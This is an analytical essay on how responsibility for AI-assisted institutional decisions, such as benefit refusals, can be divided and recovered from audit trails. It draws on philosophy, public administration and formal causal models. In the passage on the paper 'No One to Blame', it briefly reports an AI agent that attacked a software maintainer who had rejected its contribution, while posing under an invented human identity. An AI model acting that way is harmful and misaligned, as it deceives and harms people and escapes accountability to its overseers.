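# Responsibility for AI-assisted institutional decisions: whether it can be shared out and later recovered from audit trails

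## What is being shared out, and what would it mean to recover it?

An institution's decision about a person or matter is AI-assisted if an AI system produced, ranked, scored or summarised something that shaped the outcome. Banks make such decisions about loans, employers about job applications, and public agencies about benefits. These decisions are rarely the work of one person. One organisation develops or supplies the system (the provider) and another uses it (the deployer). Within the deployer, some people choose the settings, others look at individual cases, and others approve the results. When the outcome is wrong, the person affected wants to know who is responsible. The institution usually has records such as logs, approvals and case notes. Whether those records can be used to identify who is responsible depends on what "responsible" means, because when many people contribute to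 a decision, different people are responsible in different senses of the word.

### A refused claim

In an invented case, a woman applies to a public agency for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The agency runs every claim through a model that it licenses from a software company. The model compares the claim with payroll and address data and produces a score from 0 to 100, meant to show how likely the claim is to contain false information. The agency's policy team has set a cut-off of 70, and any claim above it goes to a caseworker with a suggestion to refuse. Her claim scores 78, and the caseworker confirms the refusal. At the end of the month, a manager signs off a batch of 412 refusals, including hers, before the letters go out.

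Her claim was true. She had changed jobs in March and her old employer reported her last wages late, so the payroll data showed two jobs at once. The model treated the second one as hidden income.

Real systems come close to this. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told local councils in its circular *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2020) that they would receive a monthly risk score for every live housing benefit claim, ranked from high to low, so that they could review the riskiest. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that at one time a third of councils assessed the risk of claims with software bought from private companies. In November 2026 the department was testing an AI model that picks claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for review, and it said that staff would make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select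 Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier it had told Parliament in a written answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. These official accounts describe scores used to choose claims for somebody to check. The invented agency goes further by adding a suggested refusal to the score, but the division of labour is much the same.

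### Five things called responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to AI systems and keeps four: causing an outcome, holding a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. The paper treats the duty to answer for an outcome as part of moral responsibility. That duty should be listed separately, because a person can owe an answer without deserving blame.

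**Causing the outcome.** Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In the housing case, one such set contains the late payroll report, the way the model weighs a second job, the cut-off of 70, the caseworker's confirmation and the manager's signature. Had any one of these been missing, the rest would not have been enough to produce the refusal; with a cut-off of 80, for instance, the claim would have gone through. So the old employer, the software company, the policy team, the caseworker and the manager were all causes of the refusal. The model was too, since a cause need not be a person. The test does not rank these causes or establish fault. Porter and colleagues stress that causation is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility but sufficient for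 neither, so the old employer may have been a cause of the refusal without being liable or morally responsible for it.

**Holding the role** means having the tasks and duties that come with a position. The manager's role is to see that caseworkers check claims properly, including claims the manager never opened. On Porter and colleagues' account, a model can have a task but not a duty, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. By their criteria for assigning roles sensibly, a duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. If the agency allows four minutes per claim and gives caseworkers no access to the payroll data, they have a duty to check claims that nobody in their position could fulfil, and whoever wrote the job description is partly at fault.

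**Answerability.** The person answerable for a decision must explain and justify it, and can be questioned about it. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, uses a damaged car to distinguish this from blame. A driver runs into a neighbour's parked car. The neighbour can demand an explanation at once, and can fairly complain if the driver shrugs and walks off, but must hear the explanation before blaming the driver. The driver may have swerved to avoid a child, or the steering may have failed on a well-maintained car. In either case, the driver admits doing the damage but is not to blame for it. A driver who replies "It was Jones" instead denies having anything to answer for.

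The refusal letter is in the agency's name, so the claimant can demand an explanation from the agency whether or not anyone there was at fault. The agency could reply that its payroll data were out of date and it had no means of knowing, which might be a good answer. "The system flagged your claim" is the Jones reply, and it fails because the system cannot take over the duty to answer. Duff adds that whoever must answer is presumed to be to blame, though the answer may rebut that presumption. Similarly, under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, prosecutors need not prove that a shopkeeper who sold unsafe food was at fault, but the shopkeeper escapes conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, presumably with records of what the shop did.

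**Moral blame.** Porter and colleagues require more for moral blame. The actor must have been a cause, must have been able in practice to choose otherwise (the control condition), and must have been in a position to foresee the consequences (the knowledge condition). To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. Suppose the software company had warned the policy team that one in five claims scoring between 70 and 80 was true, and the team kept the cut-off at 70 because a higher one would have missed a savings target. The team meets every condition, but the caseworker, who saw a score and a suggestion and never heard of the warning, probably does not. If the claimant's payslips were in the file and the caseworker had time to open them, however, the caseworker would share some of the blame.

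**Liability.** The liable party is the one who must, by law, compensate or be penalised. For negligence, Porter and colleagues list a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of the kind the duty covers. They leave out public law, though a claimant refused a benefit would more likely appeal than sue. A party can also be liable because of an arrangement with another. For example, an employer can be liable for its employees' wrongs. In the housing case, suppose that the agency has to pay the arrears and some compensation, and that its contract obliges the software company to reimburse losses from errors in matching payroll data. The company then bears those costs even though it gave the warning. The claimant has no such claim on the company because, with few exceptions, a contract creates duties only between the parties who signed it.

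On these facts, the caseworker played a part in causing the refusal, had a role that nobody could fill, and has a duty to explain one click. Yet the caseworker's name appears beside the refusal. Porter and colleagues describe the danger with a term from earlier research, the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to a failure absorbs the blame for a much wider one, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

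### Accountability needs somebody who asks

Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame. In the study of public administration, "accountability" has a different, more practical meaning, which comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is any person or body entitled to an account, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

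Each element excludes something that often passes for accountability. If the agency posted its cut-off and the model's documentation on a website, that would be useful transparency, but no particular body would be examining the agency on them. If the agency sent a report to a committee that had no power to question it, the agency would only be providing information. Bovens includes possible consequences because they distinguish being held to account from volunteering information, but they need not be formal punishments. An ombudsman who can only criticise still counts, since bad publicity or pressure from parliament may follow.

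The housing case involves several such relationships. The caseworker answers to the manager. The agency answers to a tribunal on whether the refusal was lawful, and its minister answers to parliament on whether the policy makes sense. The software company answers to the agency under its contract and, so far, to nobody else. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, uses the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between agent accountability, which is what someone with delegated power owes to whoever delegated it, and forensic accountability, which concerns wrongs in general, whoever suffered them. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which researchers have found highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. A software supplier can likewise meet every term of its contract while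 the claimant has nobody at the company to question.

Lechterman also argues that accountability is limited because it mainly serves to check conduct against standards that people have already settled. A tribunal can find that the agency applied its cut-off correctly, but somebody has to settle by other means whether the cut-off itself is fair, given how many of the people refused at 70 are telling the truth.

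Auditability is easily confused with explainability. A process is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct what happened and check it against a rule. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats auditability as a property of the organisation as much as of the software, since an auditor needs access to data, decisions and procedures as well as to the model. Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why a model produced a given output. An explanation of the score of 78 might be "two employers in March". That would not explain why the cut-off was 70, or why the agency attached a suggested refusal to a score.

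Neither property provides a forum, and a process can have either one without the other. If the agency kept the inputs and the exact version of the model, an auditor could rerun the claim, get 78 again and confirm that the staff followed the rules, even if nobody could interpret the model. A simple points table would be fully explainable, but it would be useless to the auditor if the agency had kept no record of which cut-off applied in April.

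Some computer scientists define accountability without a forum. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions such as sending messages or making payments. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations, and they argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. Bovens could accept that argument, since a forum with no evidence has little to ask about. But on the paper's definition, accountability becomes achievable once an auditor can determine compliance and identify the chain of responsible components from the record alone. On Bovens's definition, the agency with perfect records is still accountable to nobody until some body has the right to question it. Much of the disagreement over what records can do starts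 from this difference.

### What an audit trail contains

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of the events, versions, approvals and decisions that led to an outcome. The idea is older than AI. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an *audit trail* as a chronological record from which someone can reconstruct and examine the activities leading to an operation or event, from its beginning to its result. For the refused claim, an ordinary trail might look like this.

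| Part | Entry for the refused claim |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Claim form; payroll extract of 2 April, two employers for March |
| Model version | 4.2, live since January |
| Settings | Cut-off 70, in force since September |
| Output | Score 78, suggested outcome "refuse" |
| Human action | Caseworker 117 confirmed the refusal, 9 April, 10.42 |
| Approval | Manager signed off the batch of 412 refusals, 30 April |

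This would probably satisfy the NIST definition, but not Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026). In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, they want an organisation to record its own decisions (approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them and the limits placed on them) alongside the technical events. The settings row shows a cut-off of 70, but not who chose the figure or that anyone objected. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imagined bank whose chatbot steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was live and with which settings, who approved the release, and whether anyone made emergency changes and on whose authority. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

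A distinction in *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Records *from* a system describe how it ran, such as the score, the time and the click, while records *about* a system describe how people commissioned, built, tested and supervised it. Software can record everything in the table by itself except the last row. The software company's warning, on which the moral blame depended, is a record about the system and may exist only in somebody's inbox.

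Suppose the agency's rules require a caseworker to open the payslips before refusing a claim. The table has no field for documents opened, so nobody can tell from it whether the caseworker complied. In Nian and colleagues' formal account, if the record lacks a field that a rule depends on, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated", however many other events the system logs.

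### When responsibility counts as recovered

Responsibility for an AI-assisted decision is recovered if an outsider can later identify who made each choice, what authority and knowledge they had, what power they had to choose otherwise, and who must answer for the decision as a whole.

The test specifies an outsider because insiders can often fill gaps from memory, while a claimant or a tribunal cannot. "Who made each choice" identifies the people among the causes, and authority corresponds to role. Knowledge and the power to do otherwise are the conditions for moral blame, so an inquiry that doesn't examine them can list participants but cannot judge them fairly. The test omits liability because a court can work it out from these facts, the law and the contracts in force. Passing the test means that a forum has what it needs to decide whether anyone deserves blame.

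Unless someone has to answer for the whole decision, the claimant could reach everyone involved, get a true reply from each, and still have no explanation of why she lost her benefit. The company could reply that the model scored as specified, the policy team that a score above 70 only leads to a suggestion, the caseworker that the suggestion came from an approved system, and the manager that the batch followed procedure. Bovens describes several ways for a forum to choose whom to call. It can call the organisation as a body, which spares it from working out who did what, or the official at the top, who answers for everyone below. It can also hold any member answerable for the collective, or judge each official by his or her own contribution. Bovens thinks the last of these is morally the most adequate for punishment. It also needs the most evidence. The test requires both a record of the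 separate contributions and a single person who answers for the whole, because neither can replace the other. It leaves open whether, in some cases, nobody meets the conditions for being responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

There are good reasons to expect records can meet the test. An institution that logs versions, settings, confirmations and approvals, and ties each to an identified person, can answer questions it had no hope of answering when the only evidence of a decision was a paper file and a few people's memories. Ojewale and colleagues aim to let an organisation reconstruct what changed, when, and on whose authority, which is a technically modest goal. If the audit trail had included the policy team's choice of 70 and the company's warning about it, an investigator would have identified the team in an afternoon.

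The opposite expectation is just as reasonable. The entry "Caseworker 117 confirmed the refusal, 9 April, 10.42" would be identical if the caseworker had weighed the whole file, had looked only at the number 78, or had known that the manager sends back anything that departs from the suggestion. The entry establishes only that the step took place and who took it. Some critics go further and argue that an institution which can always prove the step took place has less reason to care whether anyone exercised judgement. The two sides can agree on every entry in the table because they disagree about what the people involved knew and whether they could have acted otherwise, which the table does not record.

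## Does responsibility disappear when a decision is spread over many actors?

As more people take part in a decision, each of them tends to know less about it and can do less to change it. Blame requires both knowledge and control. So an institution might seriously wrong somebody without any individual deserving blame, however good its records are. Political theorists wrote about this possibility in government long before philosophers began applying it to machines.

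### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways, he wrote, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses were to blame the official at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person by what they had caused and whether they had acted willingly.

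Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, explains what is wrong with the usual responses. A political leader who "takes responsibility" rarely suffers much for it, and the search for others who were responsible often ends there. If only the organisation is held responsible, its members are either all blamed equally or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson accepts fining an organisation, as long as the inquiry goes on to individuals.

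That inquiry can identify more individual fault than people expect if the investigators describe the outcome narrowly enough. Even if no one person caused all the environmental harm of an oil spill, somebody skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. In the housing case, somebody kept the cut-off at 70 after a warning, though without intending to refuse true claims. Thompson also limits ignorance as an excuse. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen a particular subordinate's lapse, because some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions.

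Thompson cites the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an inquiry that deliberately avoided assigning individual blame. In its 567-page report, the commission complained that information "was not shared" but did not identify who had failed to share it, so reformers could not tell which posts to redesign. Thompson concedes that even an inquiry that did assign blame would leave some of the harm unaccounted for, since the total can exceed what all the individuals together could reasonably answer for. For this remaining harm, Thompson proposes that the organisation appoint named overseers to monitor and repair its structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. Thompson admits that this adds to the number of people involved.

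Software adds still more actors. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) restates four levels of the problem that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, described in 1996. No single person in a software firm makes all the development decisions; separate groups of engineers write separate parts; the finished program depends on other programs; and the fault may lie in the hardware. The paper then describes the stages of a machine-learning model's development and use. Some people turn a loose aim, such as finding false claims, into something a model can predict, and choose the data. Others pick a type of model, train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure they chose. Others watch how it behaves in use. Many teams also start with another company's general-purpose model, which itself had many makers. A bias can enter with the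 data and grow when the developers choose between versions. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge".

### A gap that tracing cannot close

Tracing a decision is useful only if someone can be held responsible for it. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that with learning machines there may be no such person. People normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer when it does not. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so takes over control from the manufacturer. No manual can provide this knowledge for a machine that changes its own rules during use.

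Matthias gives the example of a tall office building whose lifts learn from the traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had adjusted their own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building had set them to behave that way. Matthias argues that statistics do not solve the problem, because a particular error can still occur even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance. Putting an expert beside every machine would not solve it either, since people often install such machines where experts are missing or too slow. Giving up the machines is unrealistic. Society must therefore either blame people for things they could not control or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

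The agency's model fits this argument only in part. It did not keep learning once in use, so the software company could test exactly what the agency would run. If the model was a neural network, nobody could inspect directly what it had learned, so the company had to infer it from tests. The company therefore had no way of knowing that this woman's late payroll entry would produce a score of 78, but it did know how often claims scoring just above the cut-off were true.

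Matthias and Thompson disagree about whether that is enough for blame. Matthias requires control over the specific behaviour that did the harm, while Thompson requires only that a competent official would have expected faults of that kind. Thompson's standard suits an agency that handles thousands of claims, because in setting a cut-off it accepts a rate of error without knowing whom the errors will affect. But an expected error rate can also serve as an excuse. In a hypothetical example from Cooper and colleagues, developers who promised 94 per cent accuracy for a skin cancer detector can pass off any single mistake as one of the expected ones. That excuse is valid only if whoever accepted the error rate can also defend it.

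### Whether the gap is real, and whether to close it

Several philosophers think Matthias's worry is overdone. Daniel Tigard denies that technology has opened a responsibility gap, because he sees responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of technology. Peter Königs argues that the burden of proof is on the pessimists, who haven't made clear when gaps occur or why they would be so bad. The housing case gives both views some support, since the agency owes the claimant an explanation no matter how little anyone could foresee. But a flexible practice can also assign responsibility to the wrong person, making the caseworker a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

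Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think the term "responsibility gap" has been used for at least four different problems. Matthias described a gap in culpability, where nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain the outcome to the person it affects, and in a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain it to the bodies that oversee them. A gap in active responsibility opens when the people who build and use a system do not see preventing harm as their job. Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps, and fixing one gap may not fix another. For example, if a confidentiality clause prevents a tribunal from seeing a model's documentation, a better contract would help the tribunal but would not change how much the caseworker is to blame.

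John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, where every option seriously wrongs someone and whoever chooses has to live with it. Handing such a choice to a machine might spare people that burden, but only if they do not then look for a human to blame. This argument is hard to extend to the refused claim. The woman lost her benefit through an error that opening the payslip would have exposed, and the choice was not tragic. Setting the cut-off did involve a trade-off between wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, but the policy team made that choice itself, and no machine spared it the burden.

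Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, holds people responsible for harm even if nobody intended it. The paper deals with networks of people and programs whose separate actions are harmless but together cause harm. Floridi's procedure is to identify the harm, trace the network that caused it, and treat every actor in that network as fully responsible unless the actor can show it was not involved. The network then corrects its behaviour, and the cycle repeats until the outcome is acceptable. Floridi bases this procedure on the training of neural networks, in which errors pass backwards through the layers, and on the legal idea of strict liability, under which someone can be liable without proof of fault.

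Two Dutch rulings show how the default can vary. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side. When a third joined a pair, the Supreme Court held in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, since any of them could easily have put things right. Boats on the river Merwede could moor up to three abreast. When a fourth tied up alongside, the same court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to move.

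Under this scheme, everyone who helped cause the refusal, from the old employer to the manager, would start out fully responsible for it. Floridi admits that this can be unfair, but replies that everyone would know the rule in advance and that it is meant mainly to prevent harm rather than to punish. That makes the scheme a reasonable way to decide who must help fix the procedure, but it is much weaker as a theory of who deserves blame. It could also make people too cautious, because caseworkers who expected to answer for every wrongful refusal might stop refusing. Evidence would also matter more, since an actor who wants to be treated like the three boats has to show how hard it would have been to put things right.

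*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some combinations of actors, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable, however hard anyone tries. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, it lists 20 conditions that produce this result and finds 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its contribution. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. The paper allows, however, that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes. A public agency that signs its own letters starts from a much better position, since the claimant at least knows whom to ask.

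### Measuring who could have changed the outcome

The arguments so far rely on examples, about which people disagree. Other research defines responsibility in terms of the decision rule, so that anyone who knows the rule and the choices can calculate who was responsible. Braham and van Hees distinguish two meanings of "many hands". One is the responsibility void, another name for a gap. The other is fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome, as the policy team might be for the cut-off and the software company for errors in matching payroll data.

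Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study procedures in which each actor acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier actors did. A logical formula γ is true for the combinations of choices that are acceptable and false for the rest. Suppose the outcome is unacceptable. Actor *i* is responsible for it if, given the earlier choices, *i* had an option that would have guaranteed an acceptable outcome whatever the later actors did. Writing vᵢ for the choice of actor *i*, the condition is

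∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

A gap is then an unacceptable outcome for which no actor is responsible, and diffusion is one for which two or more actors are responsible. This definition of responsibility is based only on power, not on what anyone knew about the likely consequences.

Their clearest example of a gap is clemency. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support the petition. Suppose both oppose it and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent. Neither the board nor the governor could have saved the prisoner alone, regardless of which decided first.

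In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility, defined as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make an actor's choice decisive. An actor whose choice was not a cause at all has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any remaining supporter's vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1.

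Now suppose the housing agency moves to a system of three flags, where two are enough for a refusal. The policy team's cut-off raises one on any claim that scores above 70. The caseworker and then the manager each decide, on their own reading of the file, whether to add another. The woman's claim gets all three. No actor alone could have changed the result, because the other two flags would still have led to a refusal, so on Jiang and Naumov's definition there is a gap. But removing any one flag would make each of the other two decisive, so k is 1 and each actor's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

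If the agency refuses a claim only when all three flags are raised, any one of the actors could have prevented the refusal, so each has degree 1. Jiang and Naumov would call this diffusion, because all three are responsible and each can blame the other two.

The two methods can give different results even under a single rule. These are the results when two flags are enough and the actors go in the order policy team, caseworker, manager.

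| Flags raised by | Degree, after Chockler and Halpern | Responsible, after Jiang and Naumov |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/2 each | Nobody (gap) |
| Policy team and caseworker | 1 each; manager 0 | Nobody (gap) |
| Policy team and manager | 1 each; caseworker 0 | Manager |
| Caseworker and manager | 1 each; policy team 0 | Caseworker and manager (diffusion) |

When the policy team and the caseworker raise flags and the manager does not, either the team or the caseworker could have prevented the refusal by not raising a flag, but neither could have guaranteed this because the manager might have added one later. Chockler and Halpern consider what would have happened given the others' actual choices, whereas Jiang and Naumov consider only what an actor could have guaranteed.

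A gap of this kind should not by itself clear anyone of blame. The philosophy paper *Being implicated* describes a man trapped under a beam in a collapsing house. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him and walk on. Two of them together could have saved him, but none could have done so alone, so the case has the same structure as the two-flag rule with every flag up. If each ignored him only because the site was dirty and the weather unpleasant, it seems right to be indignant with all three over his death.

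Degrees of responsibility need not add up to one, so nobody should use them to divide compensation. They also fall as an institution adds unnecessary approvals. When *n* actors all raise flags and *t* flags are enough, each actor has degree 1/(n − t + 1). If the agency kept its two-flag rule but had five actors raising flags instead of three, each actor's degree would drop from 1/2 to 1/4, though the claimant would be no better off.

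The figures also depend on how people respond to one another. Suppose the caseworker just copies the model's flag. If the policy team had set the cut-off at 80, neither the model nor the caseworker would have raised a flag, and the manager's flag alone would not have been enough. The policy team's degree of responsibility therefore rises to 1, while the caseworker's stays at 1/2.

### How hard gaps are to find in advance

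An agency might want to check a procedure for gaps before using it. Jiang and Naumov proved that this is hard in general when the procedure is written as a logical formula. Checking that it is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete, and checking that it is free of gaps is Π₃-complete. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other of its form, and the subscript counts the alternating groups of "for every" and "there is" conditions. A procedure has no gaps if, for every bad course of events, there is an actor with an option that works for every later choice, so the subscript is 3. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method can check all such formulas efficiently.

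This matters little for three flags, where anyone can write out the eight combinations by hand. But each further yes-or-no choice doubles the list, and twenty choices give more than a million combinations. Earlier work by Shi showed that once someone has written out the whole tree of possible choices, a computer can check it for gaps in a time that grows moderately with the size of the tree. The tree itself, though, can be enormous.

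Jiang and Naumov were surprised to find that checking for both faults together is only Π₂-complete, which is easier than checking for gaps alone. Their proof uses the fact that, in a procedure that always leaves exactly one actor responsible, no later choice can make any difference once somebody has an option that guarantees an acceptable outcome. Suppose a caseworker can grant a claim outright, while a refusal goes to a manager who can reverse it. If the manager upholds a wrongful refusal, both are responsible. The agency could remove the diffusion by taking away the manager's power to reverse refusals, or by letting the manager overturn grants as well, which would turn the caseworker into an adviser. Either change would leave one person responsible, but it would also remove somebody's power to secure the right result. Some diffusion seems acceptable if it allows a second person to correct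 a wrongful refusal.

### What the calculations need from the records

Chockler and Halpern assume that whoever calculates a degree of responsibility already knows the votes and the rule for counting them. An audit trail may record the votes but not the rule. If an investigator finds three raised flags in a log and no copy of the rule, each actor could have degree 1/2 or degree 1, depending on what the rule was. Or the manager's flag alone might have decided the outcome, with the other two serving as advice, in which case the manager has degree 1 and the others 0. The agency therefore has to keep a record of the rule in force on the day and the options open to each actor, such as whether the caseworker could grant a claim or only pass it on.

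The order of events also matters. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If a causal model leaves out the order, both throws count as causes of the breakage, each with degree of responsibility 1/2. Adding the order leaves only Suzy's throw as a cause. Similarly, if the agency's software sends a refusal as soon as two flags are up, a third flag raised an hour later did not contribute to the refusal. To establish whether a caseworker copies the AI model, an investigator would have to compare many of that caseworker's decisions.

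Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame to account for what people knew. It is the degree of responsibility an actor should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations the actor thought possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thought every rifle equally likely to be the live one, each has degree of blame 1/10.

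The same calculation applies when a true claim is refused under the two-flag rule. If a caseworker is certain that both other flags will go up and believes that one such claim in twenty is true, the degree of blame is 1/20 × 1/2, or 1/40. If the same caseworker has read the company's warning that one in five is true, the degree of blame is 1/5 × 1/2, or 1/10. The emailed warning quadruples the blame, so the investigator needs to know who received it. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care less about what a person believed than about what that person should have known, in which case a warning can count against someone who never opened it.

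The degree of blame does not amount to moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the merits of the alternatives, and say that moral judgement needs both. Thompson also wants investigators to establish which realistic alternatives each official had. The decision rule cannot settle that, because a manager may have the power to stop any refusal but no time to look at 412 of them. The basic measure does not distinguish a routine step from an unusual one either. In the original housing case, where every condition was necessary, the old employer's late wage report and the manager's signature both have degree 1. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal, since people's judgements about causes depend on it.

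These methods measure each actor's causal share in the outcome. Under the two-flag rule, a caseworker who reads the payslips carefully but misunderstands them has degree 1/2, and so does a manager who raises a flag without opening the file.

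## Which formal arrangements hide who decided?

Working out a person's share of responsibility for a refusal requires knowing which choices people made. The way an institution divides its work can hide some of those choices, even when its records are entirely accurate. Five arrangements often do this. A supplier keeps the evidence that its customer needs. Managers turn a policy into a system setting. Staff must give reasons for disagreeing with a system but not for agreeing with it. The law treats a computer's output as an official's decision. The official formally in charge of a system has no power to stop it.

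### The supplier keeps the evidence

The agency owes the claimant an explanation, but the software company holds much of what the agency would need to give one. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov for an association of privacy professionals, calls this a frequent problem. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the configuration, the thresholds or the later processing that shaped a particular result. Suppliers also update and replace their models, so a system a customer tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without version records and change logs, it may be impossible to tell which configuration produced a disputed outcome.

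The agency's log is better than that because it includes the version number, 4.2. But suppose version 4.2 was the first to treat every employer as current until that employer reported a leaving date. An engineer at the software company made that choice, and the company's release notes and test results would reveal it. The agency has only the version number, and it can see those records only if its contract gives it the right.

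*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation may not know the risks of a system it uses. The supplier may know of a risk but not disclose it, most likely to protect commercial secrets. The supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from combining parts built by different organisations and appear only when the system is in use. The housing case could easily be of this last kind. Treating an employer as current until it reports otherwise is reasonable if employers report promptly, and late entries in a payroll feed do little harm if the model allows for them. An investigator would need both the company's records of how the model treats second jobs and the agency's figures on late reporting, since neither alone would reveal the fault.

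The same paper argues that holding one member of the chain responsible for the whole of such an outcome makes no legal sense. It proposes dividing responsibility according to what each member contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That seems fair, but suppliers keep these facts to themselves, so how well responsibility can be divided depends on what they disclose.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) builds on 2023 work by Cobbe, Veale and Singh on how responsibility spreads along such chains. It adds that researchers have documented relatively few of the relationships between the organisations involved, so a claimant's lawyer may not know which companies to ask. Every boundary between organisations also gives each side somebody else to blame. One engineer told Nguyen and colleagues that an AI developer could say the fault was in someone else's component, as Boeing does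 when it blames a supplier.

### Policy stored as a setting

The agency's policy team chose the cut-off of 70 in September, seven months before anyone looked at this claim. By April it was a number in a configuration file, and the only sign of it the caseworker saw was a suggestion to refuse the claim.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls relying on a reviewer at the end of such a chain an "oversight fallacy", because objectives, weights and thresholds have already shaped what the reviewer sees. Santoro separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration or badly chosen data, from political ones, where officials never openly settled or authorised a trade-off between values. A careful caseworker may notice from the file if the model confuses two people with similar names, but if the agency has accepted that one in five claims scoring between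 70 and 80 is true, no individual file shows this.

A change log might not help much either. It may list the technician who typed in 70, and a hurried investigator could mistake the technician for the person who chose it. A memorandum written at the time would be more useful if it included the options the team considered, the errors they expected from each, their reason for choosing 70 and who approved it. In the housing case, the memorandum would have to include the savings target.

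The person who made a decision is harder to identify when a system adjusts its own aims. In Santoro's invented example, a city buys a platform to coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets, then authorises an update that lets the software set intermediate objectives. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. Police patrols increase where officers have recorded more incidents, which leads them to record still more. No single step is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain how the platform resolved the trade-offs. But somebody authorised the update, and an inquiry should start with the record of that approval.

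Explanations given to individuals can further obscure who decided. Under one popular method, the institution tells a person which inputs would have changed the result. The claimant might learn that her claim would have gone through if the payroll data had shown one employer in March. It would also have gone through with a cut-off of 80, but nobody would tell her that, because useful explanations concentrate on what the person can change. The political theorist Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that this method places responsibility for the outcome on the individual and leaves the terms of the system unquestioned. Pamuk would have governments justify the system as a whole, in language the public can follow, by how it distributes benefits and burdens. Somebody would then have to sign the agency's defence of refusing the true claims that score just above 70.

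Settings can also determine which cases get attention. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants' cases for enforcement action. Some versions let staff include or exclude people by age or nationality, according to *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International based largely on documents the Home Office had to release. The department's equality assessment refers to using the filters to find suitable cases for charter flights. A record of how a caseworker answered one recommendation might not include the filter that put the migrant at the top of the queue.

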